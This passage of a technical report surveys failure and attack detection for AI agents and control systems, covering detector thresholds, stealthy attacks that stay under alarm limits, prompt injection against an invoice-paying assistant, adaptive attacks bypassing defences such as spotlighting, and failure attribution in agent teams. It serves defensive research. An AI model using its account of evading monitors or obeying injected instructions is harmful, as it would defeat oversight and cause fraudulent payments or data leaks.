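More data from ordinary runs may not solve the problem, because these runs do not show what unfamiliar ones will look like. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). An algorithm trains only on familiar data, then must both recognise unfamiliar data and classify familiar data correctly. The task counts as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of the permitted type could achieve as the training data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the combination.

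They proved that no algorithm can do this when the combinations are unrestricted, except in trivial cases. One reason is that the same input may come from either source. The best verdict then depends on how often it comes from each, and the training data contain no unfamiliar examples from which to estimate that. For the assistant, an injected payment request may produce the same tool calls as a genuine one.

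Ruling out overlap is not enough to make learning possible if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the permitted detectors have limited flexibility (technically, a finite VC dimension). Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions, for example when there is no overlap, the set of possible inputs is finite, and the family of detectors can separate those inputs in almost any way.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular agent. A detector may do well if failures look different from successes, as they did in some of SAFE's tests, but a developer who has only successful runs can't check whether they do.

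### Shared blind spots

Adding a second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 per cent of failures, and an alarm from either one stops the agent. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4 per cent. If they always miss the same failures, the second detector adds nothing and the miss rate stays at 20 per cent. Between these extremes, with a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses,

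share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12 per cent, three times the figure for independent detectors.

Correlated errors are a particular concern when a language model judges an agent built on the same model or a closely related one. If the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice because it fails to detect anything suspicious in the wording, a judge with similar training may well miss the fraud too. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the payment is safe. An attacker can also search for such gaps, which is the subject of the next section.

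The runway experiment includes an example of this dependence. With heavy noise, the internal monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the network's errors, while the appearance monitor caught them all. The internal monitor relies on values that the network computes for each runway it detects, so noise that disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor. It may also have had nothing to check when the network detected no runway. The appearance monitor avoids this weakness because it works directly on the picture.

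For the assistant, this suggests pairing a language-model judge with a check that uses different evidence, such as comparing the account number with the bank's records. A second language model that reads the same email is less likely to add anything.

### Cheap checks first

Two independent detectors can also reduce false alarms if an alarm counts only when both raise it. In the example of 10,000 runs, a second detector with the same error rates could recheck the 209 alarms from the first. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about nine real alarms and four false ones remain, so the share of real alarms rises from under 5 to about 69 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, however, 43 false alarms remain and the share of real alarms is about 17 per cent.

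This arrangement also saves money. The first detector can be a fast check of every run, such as SAFE's small network, and the second can be a large language model or a person who examines only the 2 per cent of runs that the first one flagged. But the second detector never examines a failure that the first one missed, so the first threshold should be low enough to let some extra false alarms through.

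Dario and colleagues also ran the checks that need little computation first, but in their design a rejection by any monitor is final. This catches more errors, because one monitor can catch what another misses, but it also adds together the monitors' false alarms. The design suits a system that can safely discard a result, for instance by waiting for the next camera image. Requiring confirmation makes more sense when each interruption is very disruptive.

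### When people have to read the alerts

At ten minutes each, investigating the 209 alarms in the example takes a person about 35 hours, about 33 of them on runs that were fine. The bigger danger is that the supervisor gets used to finding nothing and starts dismissing alarms without investigating them. Wilkins and colleagues expected people to soon ignore a monitor that alerted them to every possible problem. They judged that a monitor would probably be useless in fast-paced work if about 86 per cent of its alarms were false, as in an intensive-care study they cite, and in this example the share is above 95 per cent.

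Their own monitors, which helped a person supervise army units or teams of robots, estimated how valuable each alert would be to that person before showing it. The value depended on the current plan, since the same event can ruin one plan and be irrelevant to another. The designers also tried to prevent cascades of alerts, such as a new one every time a late vehicle falls further behind. Experts in the two fields judged fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts to be unwanted. This result is encouraging, but it dates from 2003 and does not measure how many important events the monitors failed to report.

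A simple way to estimate an alert's value is to multiply the probability that it is real by the harm that a prompt response would prevent. A 5 per cent chance that a 10,000-euro payment is fraudulent means an expected loss of 500 euros. A 60 per cent chance that the assistant has paid a 20-euro invoice twice means an expected loss of 12 euros. The supervisor should see the alert about the large payment first, even though it is much more likely to be false.

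Such a ranking is only as good as the probabilities it uses, and an agent's own confidence may be a poor source for them. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination means that the agent reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that always reports 80 per cent confidence and succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose which runs to check.

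Ranking alerts can also hide failures. If the supervisor has time for only the top 50 alerts, nobody learns whether the other 159 included a real failure, and the detector's developers get no new examples from them. Reviewing a small random sample of the low-ranked alerts, and of the runs that raised no alarm, would provide an estimate of how many failures go unreviewed.

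## Detecting an intruder who adapts to the detector

Unlike a worn sensor, which drifts the same way whether or not it is monitored, an intruder may know which monitor is running and choose an attack that it won't flag. This undermines the usual test of a detector, which is to run it on a fixed set of failures and count how many it catches at each threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold. If the engineer lowers the threshold, this attacker switches to a gentler attack, so the detector catches nothing at any setting. They propose instead measuring how much harm an attack can do without raising an alarm.

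### Signatures, anomalies and specifications

The oldest kind of intrusion detector uses signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. The invoice-paying assistant's developer might block any email containing a sentence from an earlier injection. Signatures raise few false alarms and let the supervisor identify the kind of attack, but an intruder can get past one by changing the part of the attack it matches.

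An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has described, but an intruder can evade it by imitating normal behaviour. A specification check, such as the temporal rules described earlier, tests only whether an action is allowed, regardless of whether it is unusual or who requested it.

Specification checks are especially useful when a harmful command is correct in form and comes from an authorised sender. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone's parachute. The documentation of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, says that the parachute should open only if the motors are armed, the drone is above a minimum height and it is not climbing. Earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce these conditions. A monitor called DATUM can enforce them by checking each command before it reaches the autopilot, which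 also protects the drone from a careless pilot.

The check depends on the quality of its rules. The safe range for one autopilot setting can depend on the values of others, so a monitor that checks each setting separately may pass a dangerous combination. An intruder who controls the drone's network software might also route commands around the monitor. Amorim and colleagues therefore use seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of isolation, to keep DATUM and the autopilot in a part of the system that the network software can't reach.

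### Comparing readings with predictions

Checking who sent a message doesn't help when the sender is an insider. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite an attack in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, where an insider with detailed knowledge of a waste system made it leak millions of litres of sewage. In a physical system, however, a monitor can also check whether sensor readings are consistent with the physics. If a tank's inlet is open and its outlet is closed, the water must rise, so a constant level reading means that either the sensor is wrong or the valves are not in the positions the controller has recorded.

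The monitor predicts each reading from the earlier readings and the commands sent since, then calculates the residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

For the tank, the predicted rise in one second is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. With a net inflow of 0.01 cubic metres a second and a base of 2 square metres, the level should rise by 5 millimetres. If the sensor measures a rise of 3 millimetres, the residual is −2 millimetres. When the physics is too complicated to write down, engineers can fit a model to recordings of normal operation.

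Residuals are rarely exactly zero, because sensors and processes are noisy. The chi-squared test measures a residual against the noise. For one sensor whose residuals normally have a standard deviation σ, the test statistic is

z = (r / σ)²

For several sensors, the test statistic is z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each residual normally varies and which ones vary together. The monitor raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. This is called the chi-squared test because z follows the chi-squared distribution if the noise is normally distributed.

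*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to calculate the threshold α from the false alarm rate the engineer wants. With one sensor, a rate of 1 per cent gives a threshold of 6.63, which a residual reaches at about 2.6 standard deviations, and a rate of 5 per cent gives 3.84.

These rates are per reading, so a sensor that reports once a second causes a false alarm every 100 seconds on average at the 1 per cent setting. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the expected time between false alarms, which an operator can judge more easily.

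### Adding up small deviations

The chi-squared test examines one reading at a time, so it misses a deviation that is always small but never goes away. The cumulative sum (often called CUSUM) adds deviations up:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − d)

Here r(k) is the absolute value of the residual at step k, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) uses the sum in this form. The sum starts at zero, and when it exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets it to zero.

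Suppose d is 1, the alarm threshold is 3, and every residual is 1.5. Each reading adds 0.5.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The sum first exceeds 3 at the seventh reading. A test that raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds 2 never raises one, however long the deviation lasts.

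The allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or the sum will climb to the threshold by itself. Murguia and Ruths add up values of z instead of plain residuals, and prove that the sum stays bounded if the allowance exceeds the number of sensors, which is the average value of z when nothing is wrong. But a larger allowance also hides larger residuals. In the example, a constant residual of 0.9 would never raise the sum above zero.

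### How much harm can go unnoticed

In the same example, an informed intruder who avoids an alarm for n readings can make the residuals add up to at most 3 + n under the cumulative sum and 2n under the single-reading limit. After 100 readings, these maximums are 103 and 200. The cumulative sum roughly halves the total an intruder can reach undetected, but no fixed threshold can reduce it to zero, because the intruder can stay just below the threshold.

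Urbina and colleagues turn this into a measure for comparing detectors. For each threshold, they find the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plot it against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

Ordinary tests can overstate how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. In a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research, researchers found that their cumulative test caught every attack they tried at first, including one on a pump that a single-reading test missed. A conventional evaluation would have reported 100 per cent detection. The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the monitor's model and thresholds and wanted to make the water acidic. A pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. When the monitor made its predictions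 with a linear model, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in under three minutes without raising an alarm. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker could do it whichever of the models the monitor used.

The results for a water tank were better. The inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1, so an attacker needs to hide an error of 0.3 metres. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, a single-reading test let the tank overflow unless the engineers set the threshold so low that false alarms were very frequent. A cumulative sum could prevent the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes (eight or nine a day), which Urbina and colleagues consider tolerable. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal running, enough for only about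 three false alarms.

Murguia and Ruths derive a formula for the harm possible under the chi-squared test. They measure harm as the error that the attack adds to the controller's estimate of the system's state. For a simple system with one sensor and one quantity to estimate, it comes to

largest error = g√α / (1 − f)

where g is how far a residual of one standard deviation shifts the estimate, and f is the share of an error that persists from one step to the next. If half of each error persists, the limit is 2g√α. If 99 per cent persists, it is 100g√α. If errors grow by themselves, as they do in a system that is unstable without its controller, there is no limit.

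A stricter threshold reduces the largest error only modestly, because that error scales with the square root of α. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent lowers α from 6.63 to 3.84 and produces five times as many false alarms, but it reduces the largest error by only about 24 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the intruder avoids all alarms. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, note that noise triggers alarms at a predictable rate even in normal operation. An operator who only counts alarms could miss an attack that keeps to this rate but causes much larger deviations each time it triggers an alarm. The operator should therefore also check how far each reading exceeds the threshold. Hashemi and colleagues propose filtering rapid fluctuations out of the residual before testing it. This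 makes slow, small deviations easier to distinguish from noise, but it also weakens the trace of an attack that fluctuates rapidly.

Griffioen and colleagues measure harm by how long an attack can continue undetected before the system becomes too likely to leave its safe range. They calculate a cautious limit on this time, so the designer can make sure that trusted software takes back control within it. (The section on stopping and correcting actions covers recovery.) Their calculation assumes that the intruder has not altered the detector.

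### When no monitor can tell

Some attacks cannot be detected by any test. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows when this happens in systems that follow linear equations. An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced exactly the same readings without it by starting from a different state.

Suppose, for example, that a water tank's level sensor has read 10 centimetres too high from the beginning. Its record is identical to that of a tank that started 10 centimetres fuller, so no monitor that reads only this sensor and the flow meters can distinguish the two. If the error starts halfway through the run, the reading jumps without any water flowing in, and a monitor that also reads the flow meters can detect it.

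A monitor has to compare readings over time to notice such a jump. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if a monitor only checks whether simultaneous readings agree, it can't detect any attack that changes the physical process but leaves the sensors alone, because the readings still agree whatever state the process is in.

For a monitor that does use the system's equations, the condition for an undetectable attack is algebraic. The system's state x and its readings y follow

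Eẋ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du

where u is the attack and the capital letters are matrices that describe the system. (Known commands drop out of the calculation.) An undetectable attack exists if some number s, some non-zero state x and some attack g satisfy

(sE − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0

The condition means that the attack and its effect on the system can develop together so that they cancel out in every reading. Designers can use it to calculate the smallest number of sensors and internal variables an intruder would need to control. Adding a sensor that raises this number may help more than adjusting a threshold.

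Real systems are noisy and only approximately linear. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and noise may also hide attacks that could otherwise be detected.

Some monitors add a small secret signal to the commands and check that it appears in the sensor readings. This exposes an intruder who replays old recordings, because they contain the wrong signal. Griffioen and colleagues write that such active methods must be used where passive ones fail, whereas Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an added signal does not affect whether undetectable attacks exist. The two claims concern different attackers. The proof covers one who knows the system's equations and can cancel the attack's effects in the readings while leaving the secret signal intact.

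Another active method keeps changing the system's parameters, so that the intruder's knowledge of the equations, which the proof assumes, goes out of date. Chamanbaz and colleagues instead assume a weaker intruder, who can't alter the commands and the sensor readings at the same time. They say that an intruder with access to both could stay hidden, so a designer who relies on their detector should protect the two channels separately.

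### Prompt injection

No equation predicts what the next email will contain, so a tool-using agent has nothing quite like a residual. A developer can look for prompt injection in the text before the language model reads it, or in the tool calls the model makes afterwards.

An input detector might search for known phrases or use a classifier trained on earlier injections. But wording alone may not distinguish the false invoice from an honest supplier's message, because honest suppliers also change banks and can use the same words.

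Attackers can also rewrite a message until it gets through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). One was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Researchers had evaluated it on benchmarks of known attacks. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

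A check at the tool call depends less on wording. If payments may go only to approved accounts, it doesn't matter how an email persuaded the assistant to request a different one. The provenance checks described earlier can also establish where an account number came from. The intruder can still adapt by taking only actions that the rules allow, which is equivalent to staying below a threshold.

The harm an intruder can do without raising an alarm is a useful measure here too. Suppose the developer lets the assistant pay new suppliers up to 500 euros at a time without asking. An intruder who obtained 20 such payments in a month could take 10,000 euros without breaking the rule. The developer could instead keep a cumulative sum of payments to new suppliers, subtract 20 euros from it each day, and require approval for any payment that would take it above 500. An intruder could then take at most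 500 + 30 × 20, or 1,100 euros, in 30 days without approval. This rule limits the loss even though it doesn't identify which payments are fraudulent.

Dongol's own method restricts the agent's tools instead of trying to recognise injections. It applies to agents that commit to a plan of tool calls before they read anything untrusted. When such an agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. For example, an assistant that only has to summarise an email loses the ability to fetch web pages before it can act on an instruction in the email to fetch one.

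Dongol proves that an injection then reveals nothing about the user's data beyond what the same plan would have revealed with a model that ignores injections. Proof-checking software has verified the proof. The proof covers any injected instruction the model might obey, so rewording the attack doesn't help. However, it assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call, and that the model doesn't use secrets or the monitor's responses to decide when to obey.

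If the monitor delays the withdrawal until just before the agent looks up a secret, an injection may already have sent out private data that an earlier session left in the agent's memory.

This protection would make the invoice-paying assistant useless, because it has to read invoices before it can pay them. Approvals are more flexible, but Dongol shows that if the user approves the use of a tool without approving the exact message or payment, an injected call can use up that approval. Approving the exact contents prevents this, though an attacker who can observe the timing of the agent's messages may still learn something. The proofs cover only leaks of information, so they don't rule out a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing to the attacker.

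### Fixed rules and varied attacks

Fixed rules can perform very differently when the agent's language model changes. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) extracted eight temporal rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's banking and office tasks. Each rule matches a certain set of tool calls followed within five steps by a certain harmful call. Zhang then ran the same attacks on agents built on eight models and measured the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it caught.

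To measure the variety of the attacks, Zhang grouped similar sequences of tool calls into patterns and calculated their Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of attacks that follow each pattern. If all attacks follow one pattern, H is 0 bits. If they are spread equally over eight patterns, it is 3. The ceiling in the table is the combined share of the eight most common patterns, which Zhang argues is the most that eight rules can catch.

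| Model | Variety (bits) | Ceiling | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Recall falls as variety rises, with a correlation of −0.87. The models' general capability scores did not predict recall. Zhang infers that fixed rules suit some models but can't work for others, and proposes collecting at least 50 attack runs on a new model to estimate the variety before choosing a monitor.

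The ceiling follows almost directly from how Zhang defines a rule. If each rule covers exactly one pattern, eight rules can cover at most eight patterns, and the best choice is the eight most common. But a rule can be broader than that. For example, a rule against paying accounts outside an approved list covers every sequence of calls that ends in such a payment. The ceiling therefore applies to narrow rules like those in the study, although Zhang claims it for any fixed pattern-matching monitor.

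The measurements don't fit the definition well either. Zhang reports that one pattern accounts for about 96 per cent of attacks on the GPT and DeepSeek models. If a rule covers a pattern completely or not at all, the monitor should catch either at least 96 per cent of those attacks or at most 4 per cent. On GPT-4o mini it caught 69 per cent. The patterns are probably too loose, so a rule matches only some of the attacks in each one.

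The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also inconsistent. The seven largest groups contain 40 per cent of the 135 attacks the monitor missed, which would put the ceiling near 38 per cent, not 27. The reported variety of 2.81 bits is the value for seven equally common patterns and leaves out the 60 per cent of missed attacks that fit no group. Counting each of those attacks as its own pattern would give about 5.9 bits.

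When Zhang extracted new rules from attacks on Gemini itself, recall did not rise above 6 per cent. Zhang attributes this to the ceiling, but a ceiling of 27 per cent would have left plenty of room for improvement.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, because it is still −0.96 without the two Gemini models. But there were only eight models, some from the same developer, and all were tested with one set of rules on one benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the rules, which came from attacks on GPT-4o mini, work less well on models that use tools differently, however varied the attacks are. Zhang accepts that this mismatch accounts for part of the gap between recall and the ceiling.

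The attacks Zhang tested did not adapt to the monitor. Zhang acknowledges that an intruder who knew about the variety test could vary the attacks on purpose, so low variety in sample attacks doesn't guarantee good coverage later. For models with more than 2 bits of variety, Zhang recommends probabilistic monitors such as ProbGuard or neural classifiers, but did not test either on these attacks.

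## Finding which part failed and whether it was attacked

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but usually not which part failed or why. Suppose a drone's reported position is 40 metres from where its speed and heading imply it should be. Its satellite receiver may be broken, its navigation software may contain a bug, or somebody nearby may be transmitting a forged satellite signal. A residual test could raise the same alarm in all three cases, but each needs a different response. Switching to a spare receiver fixes a broken receiver but doesn't help against a forged signal, because the spare picks up the same signal. Restarting the software might clear a bug but can't help with the other two problems.

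Bulusu's *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* classifies disturbances by their origin, the layer of the system where they first appear, and their effect. A drifting sensor and a forged satellite signal both appear at the sensor layer and corrupt its readings. They differ only in origin, which may not be clear from the readings alone. Problems can also arise without an attack when every component works as designed. For example, a drone can become unstable if it takes on a heavy load and its software keeps the old control settings.

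Attacks can also closely resemble faults. Bulusu describes one in which sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and give false rotation readings, which can destabilise the drone. An engineer who looked only at the gyroscope's data would probably conclude that the gyroscope was faulty.

### Reasoning from a model of the parts

Model-based diagnosis compares readings with a model of how each component works, and looks for the faults that would best explain the difference. Raymond Reiter published a general theory of it in 1987. Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak built Livingstone, the diagnosis program in NASA's Remote Agent software, which flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. Livingstone works roughly as follows:

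1. Engineers list the modes each component can be in, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck shut" for a valve. For each mode they describe how the component behaves, and they estimate how likely each fault is.
2. From the commands sent so far, Livingstone works out which mode each component should be in and predicts the readings.
3. If a reading contradicts a prediction, Livingstone traces the prediction back to the assumptions behind it. These form a conflict, a set of assumptions that can't all be true.
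4. Livingstone searches for sets of faults that resolve every conflict, starting with the likeliest.

The models are coarse, which keeps the reasoning fast enough for a spacecraft's computer. For example, they distinguish "flow" from "no flow" but don't include the flow rate.

In an invented example, an engine has three components that can fail. The fuel valve has a 1 per cent chance of sticking shut, the flow meter has a 2 per cent chance of breaking, and the accelerometer has a 1 per cent chance of breaking. A broken instrument can show any reading. The software commands the valve to open, so the model predicts that fuel will flow and the spacecraft will accelerate, but the flow meter reads zero.

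The valve and the meter can't both be working, so the assumptions that each one works form a conflict. On this evidence alone, a broken meter is about twice as likely as a stuck valve.

If the accelerometer shows acceleration, there is a second conflict, because its reading implies that the engine is burning fuel and the meter's reading implies that it isn't. A broken meter alone would explain both conflicts. Otherwise, the valve must be stuck and the accelerometer must be broken.

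- Meter only: 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0196
- Valve and accelerometer: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0001

The broken meter is about 200 times as likely, so the software can ignore the meter and keep the engine running. If the accelerometer shows no acceleration, the second conflict is between the valve and the accelerometer. A stuck valve is then 49 times as likely as two broken instruments, so the software should open a back-up valve if there is one.

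If each component either works or fails, three components have eight possible combinations of states, and 50 have more than a quadrillion. Livingstone can skip every combination that leaves a known conflict unresolved, which makes the search manageable.

The method depends on the engineers modelling the right faults, although they can add an "unknown" mode, which predicts nothing, to cover faults they missed. The method's probabilities are also a poor guide to attacks. In the example, two broken instruments seem unlikely only because the calculation treats their failures as independent. That assumption is often reasonable for accidents, but an intruder who can forge one instrument's readings may well be able to forge the other's.

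### Trees of faults and attacks

An attack-fault tree has a harmful event at its root, and its branches lead to the combinations of faults and attacks that could cause that event. Cardoso and colleagues attach an observable event, such as a radiation reading or a move command, to each node below the root so that the tree can become a monitor. Engineers still have to draw the tree and choose the events by hand.

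Logical gates connect the nodes, and each gate translates into a pattern of events for the monitor to look for. The table shows the patterns for three events, a, b and c.

| Gate | Meaning | Pattern in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OR | At least one event | a, or b, or c |
| AND | All events, in any order | a, b and c, in any of six orders |
| Ordered AND | All events, in a fixed order | a, then b, then c |
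| Voting (2 of 3) | At least two events | a, then b or c; or b, then a or c; or c, then a or b |

Listing every possible order becomes impractical for large voting gates. A gate that needs five events out of ten would require 30,240 sequences. Cardoso and colleagues therefore nest smaller patterns inside larger ones, which is easier to read and extend.

The root of the nuclear inspection rover's tree is "rover damaged by radiation". One branch covers the camera, with a voting gate that requires two of three problems: a blurry image, an unrecognised image or data in the wrong format. This prevents a single noisy image from triggering the branch. Another branch uses ordered gates, because a high reading matters only if the rover then fails to leave properly.

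Before testing, the researchers removed the camera and battery branches, leaving two branches for faults and two for attacks. In the fault branches, the rover stays too long after a high reading. In the attack branches, someone changes the rover's destination while it is being sent to the route planner. One branch of each type covers a rover driving to a waypoint, and the other covers a rover that has arrived.

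The monitors recognised all four example traces of faults and attacks, and reported nothing on four others that the researchers considered harmless. The overhead stayed almost constant as the number of waypoints grew. A supervisor can also see which branch matched, which is more informative than an alarm alone. But eight traces are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers didn't test the voting or unordered AND gates, because they had removed the branches containing them.

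The diagnosis also depends on the details of each branch. In one of the "harmless" traces, the rover measures 257 and moves on to the next waypoint within two seconds, although the mission rules require it to go to the entrance for decontamination. The printed formula for an attack has a worse gap. It applies only if the original command sent the rover somewhere other than the entrance, so it would miss an intruder who diverted a rover that was on its way to decontamination. (The monitor code printed in the same paper leaves this condition out, so the formula and the code don't match.)

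### Why the events rarely prove an attack

Cardoso and colleagues caution that run-time events alone can't establish that a system was attacked. They take this point from the developers of R2U2, a monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft with case studies on NASA's DragonEye drone. Confirming an attack requires a detailed later analysis of how the system behaved during and after the suspected attack.

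In the rover's attack branches, the label "attack" is therefore only the designer's assumption about why the two destinations differ. If a software bug changes the destination in one run out of 1,000 and an intruder does so in one run out of 10,000, only one alarm in 11 from that branch is an attack.

Evidence from outside the branch can shift those odds. For the rover, a log of which program published each destination would help. A destination from an unknown program would point to an intruder. One from the usual program would make a bug more likely, though an intruder might have taken over that program. The label is still useful as a hypothesis, but it shouldn't be the only reason for an action that would be harmful if the cause were a fault.

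### Comparing teammates

When agents work in a team, comparing each one's behaviour with that of the others can also provide evidence. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2000) describes failures among simulated helicopter pilots. In one run, three helicopters flew towards a waypoint where two attackers were supposed to land while the third, a scout, flew on. One attacker's sensor failed, so it never detected the waypoint and continued towards the enemy with the scout. In another run, an attacker missed the scout's radio message and stayed behind indefinitely.

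None of the agents noticed these failures, because each took the absence of messages to mean that all was well. People watching the simulation usually noticed them quickly. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports on the helicopters and on a team of simulated footballers. In a preliminary count, more than 30 per cent of the failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between teammates, such as disagreement about which plan they were carrying out.

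Socially attentive monitoring checks those relationships. The monitor stores a model of how the teammates' plans or positions should relate, infers from each agent's visible behaviour which plan it is probably following, and compares the inferred plans with the model. In the first example, a landed helicopter must have switched to the waiting plan, while an attacker that is still flying must be following the old one. The monitor can detect this disagreement without identifying which sensor failed.

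Visible behaviour is often ambiguous, though. A helicopter flying forward might be following the old plan or acting as the scout in the new one. A central monitor can assume that teammates agree whenever their behaviour allows it, which avoids false alarms but misses some failures, or assume that they disagree whenever their behaviour allows it, which catches every failure but causes false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe proved that a central monitor can guarantee either no false alarms or no missed failures, but only if it watches the whole team.

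They also proved that a simpler arrangement can avoid both kinds of error. Each agent compares its own plan, which it knows for certain, with the apparent plans of a few key teammates whose behaviour visibly changes with the plan. The lost attacker would learn nothing from the scout, which flies forward under both plans, but the other attacker's landing would reveal the problem. These guarantees cover only disagreements about plans, so the method would not detect the failure if all three helicopters missed the waypoint.

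A disagreement also doesn't show which agent is wrong. In the first example, two of the three helicopters kept flying, so a simple majority vote on behaviour would have flagged the one that had correctly landed.

Distances between teammates can sometimes settle the question. Vijay, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults*, have robots measure how far apart they are and compare the results with their reported positions. If every distance to drone C is wrong and all the others are right, one correction to C's position explains everything. Their method looks for the fewest such corrections, x, that satisfy

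Φ(p + x) = y

where p is the list of reported positions, y is the list of measured distances and Φ calculates distances from positions. Counting corrections exactly takes too long, so in practice the software minimises their total size.

The method doesn't require any robot to be trusted in advance, and in simulation it worked on drones receiving forged satellite signals. However, it treats attacks and faults alike and assumes that only a small share of the team is affected. If an intruder shifted every drone's reported position by the same amount, the distances between them would still match.

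### Blaming a step in a language-model team

Teams of language-model agents divide a task among roles such as planner, web searcher and programmer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces from such teams. The study found that coordination breakdowns and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. These agents may carry on for many steps after a bad decision, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure.

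Failure attribution means finding the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents looking for the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent made the decisive error when it misread this as Quincy and Honolulu, and later agents only passed the mistake on to the final answer.

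Most of this research starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. It contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 by hand-built teams, averaging 51.6. *AgenTracer*, which trained a small model to find the responsible agent and step, reported that the reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10 per cent accurate at this task.

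The best results in two comparisons from 2026 are much higher, but still too low to rely on. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their own method alongside ten earlier ones, which they reran with current models. Guo and colleagues compared eight methods using a single model, Jev. In each row of the table, the agent and step figures may come from different methods.

| Failed runs | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
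|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | Yes | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, short runs | No | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, longer runs | No | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| LongRCA, average 156 steps | No | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The first row is less realistic than the others because the methods received the correct answer to the team's task, which a supervisor usually doesn't have. But having the answer may not help much. Without it, BLADE identified the right step in 86 of the 184 Who&When runs, as many as CoLFA did with it, although the two used different models.

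Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, since an agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole record and simply asked which agent and step were at fault, it named the right agent in 62 per cent of the longer runs but the right step in only 3 per cent. The figure for steps matters more to a developer who needs to find and fix the mistake.

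### How the better methods work

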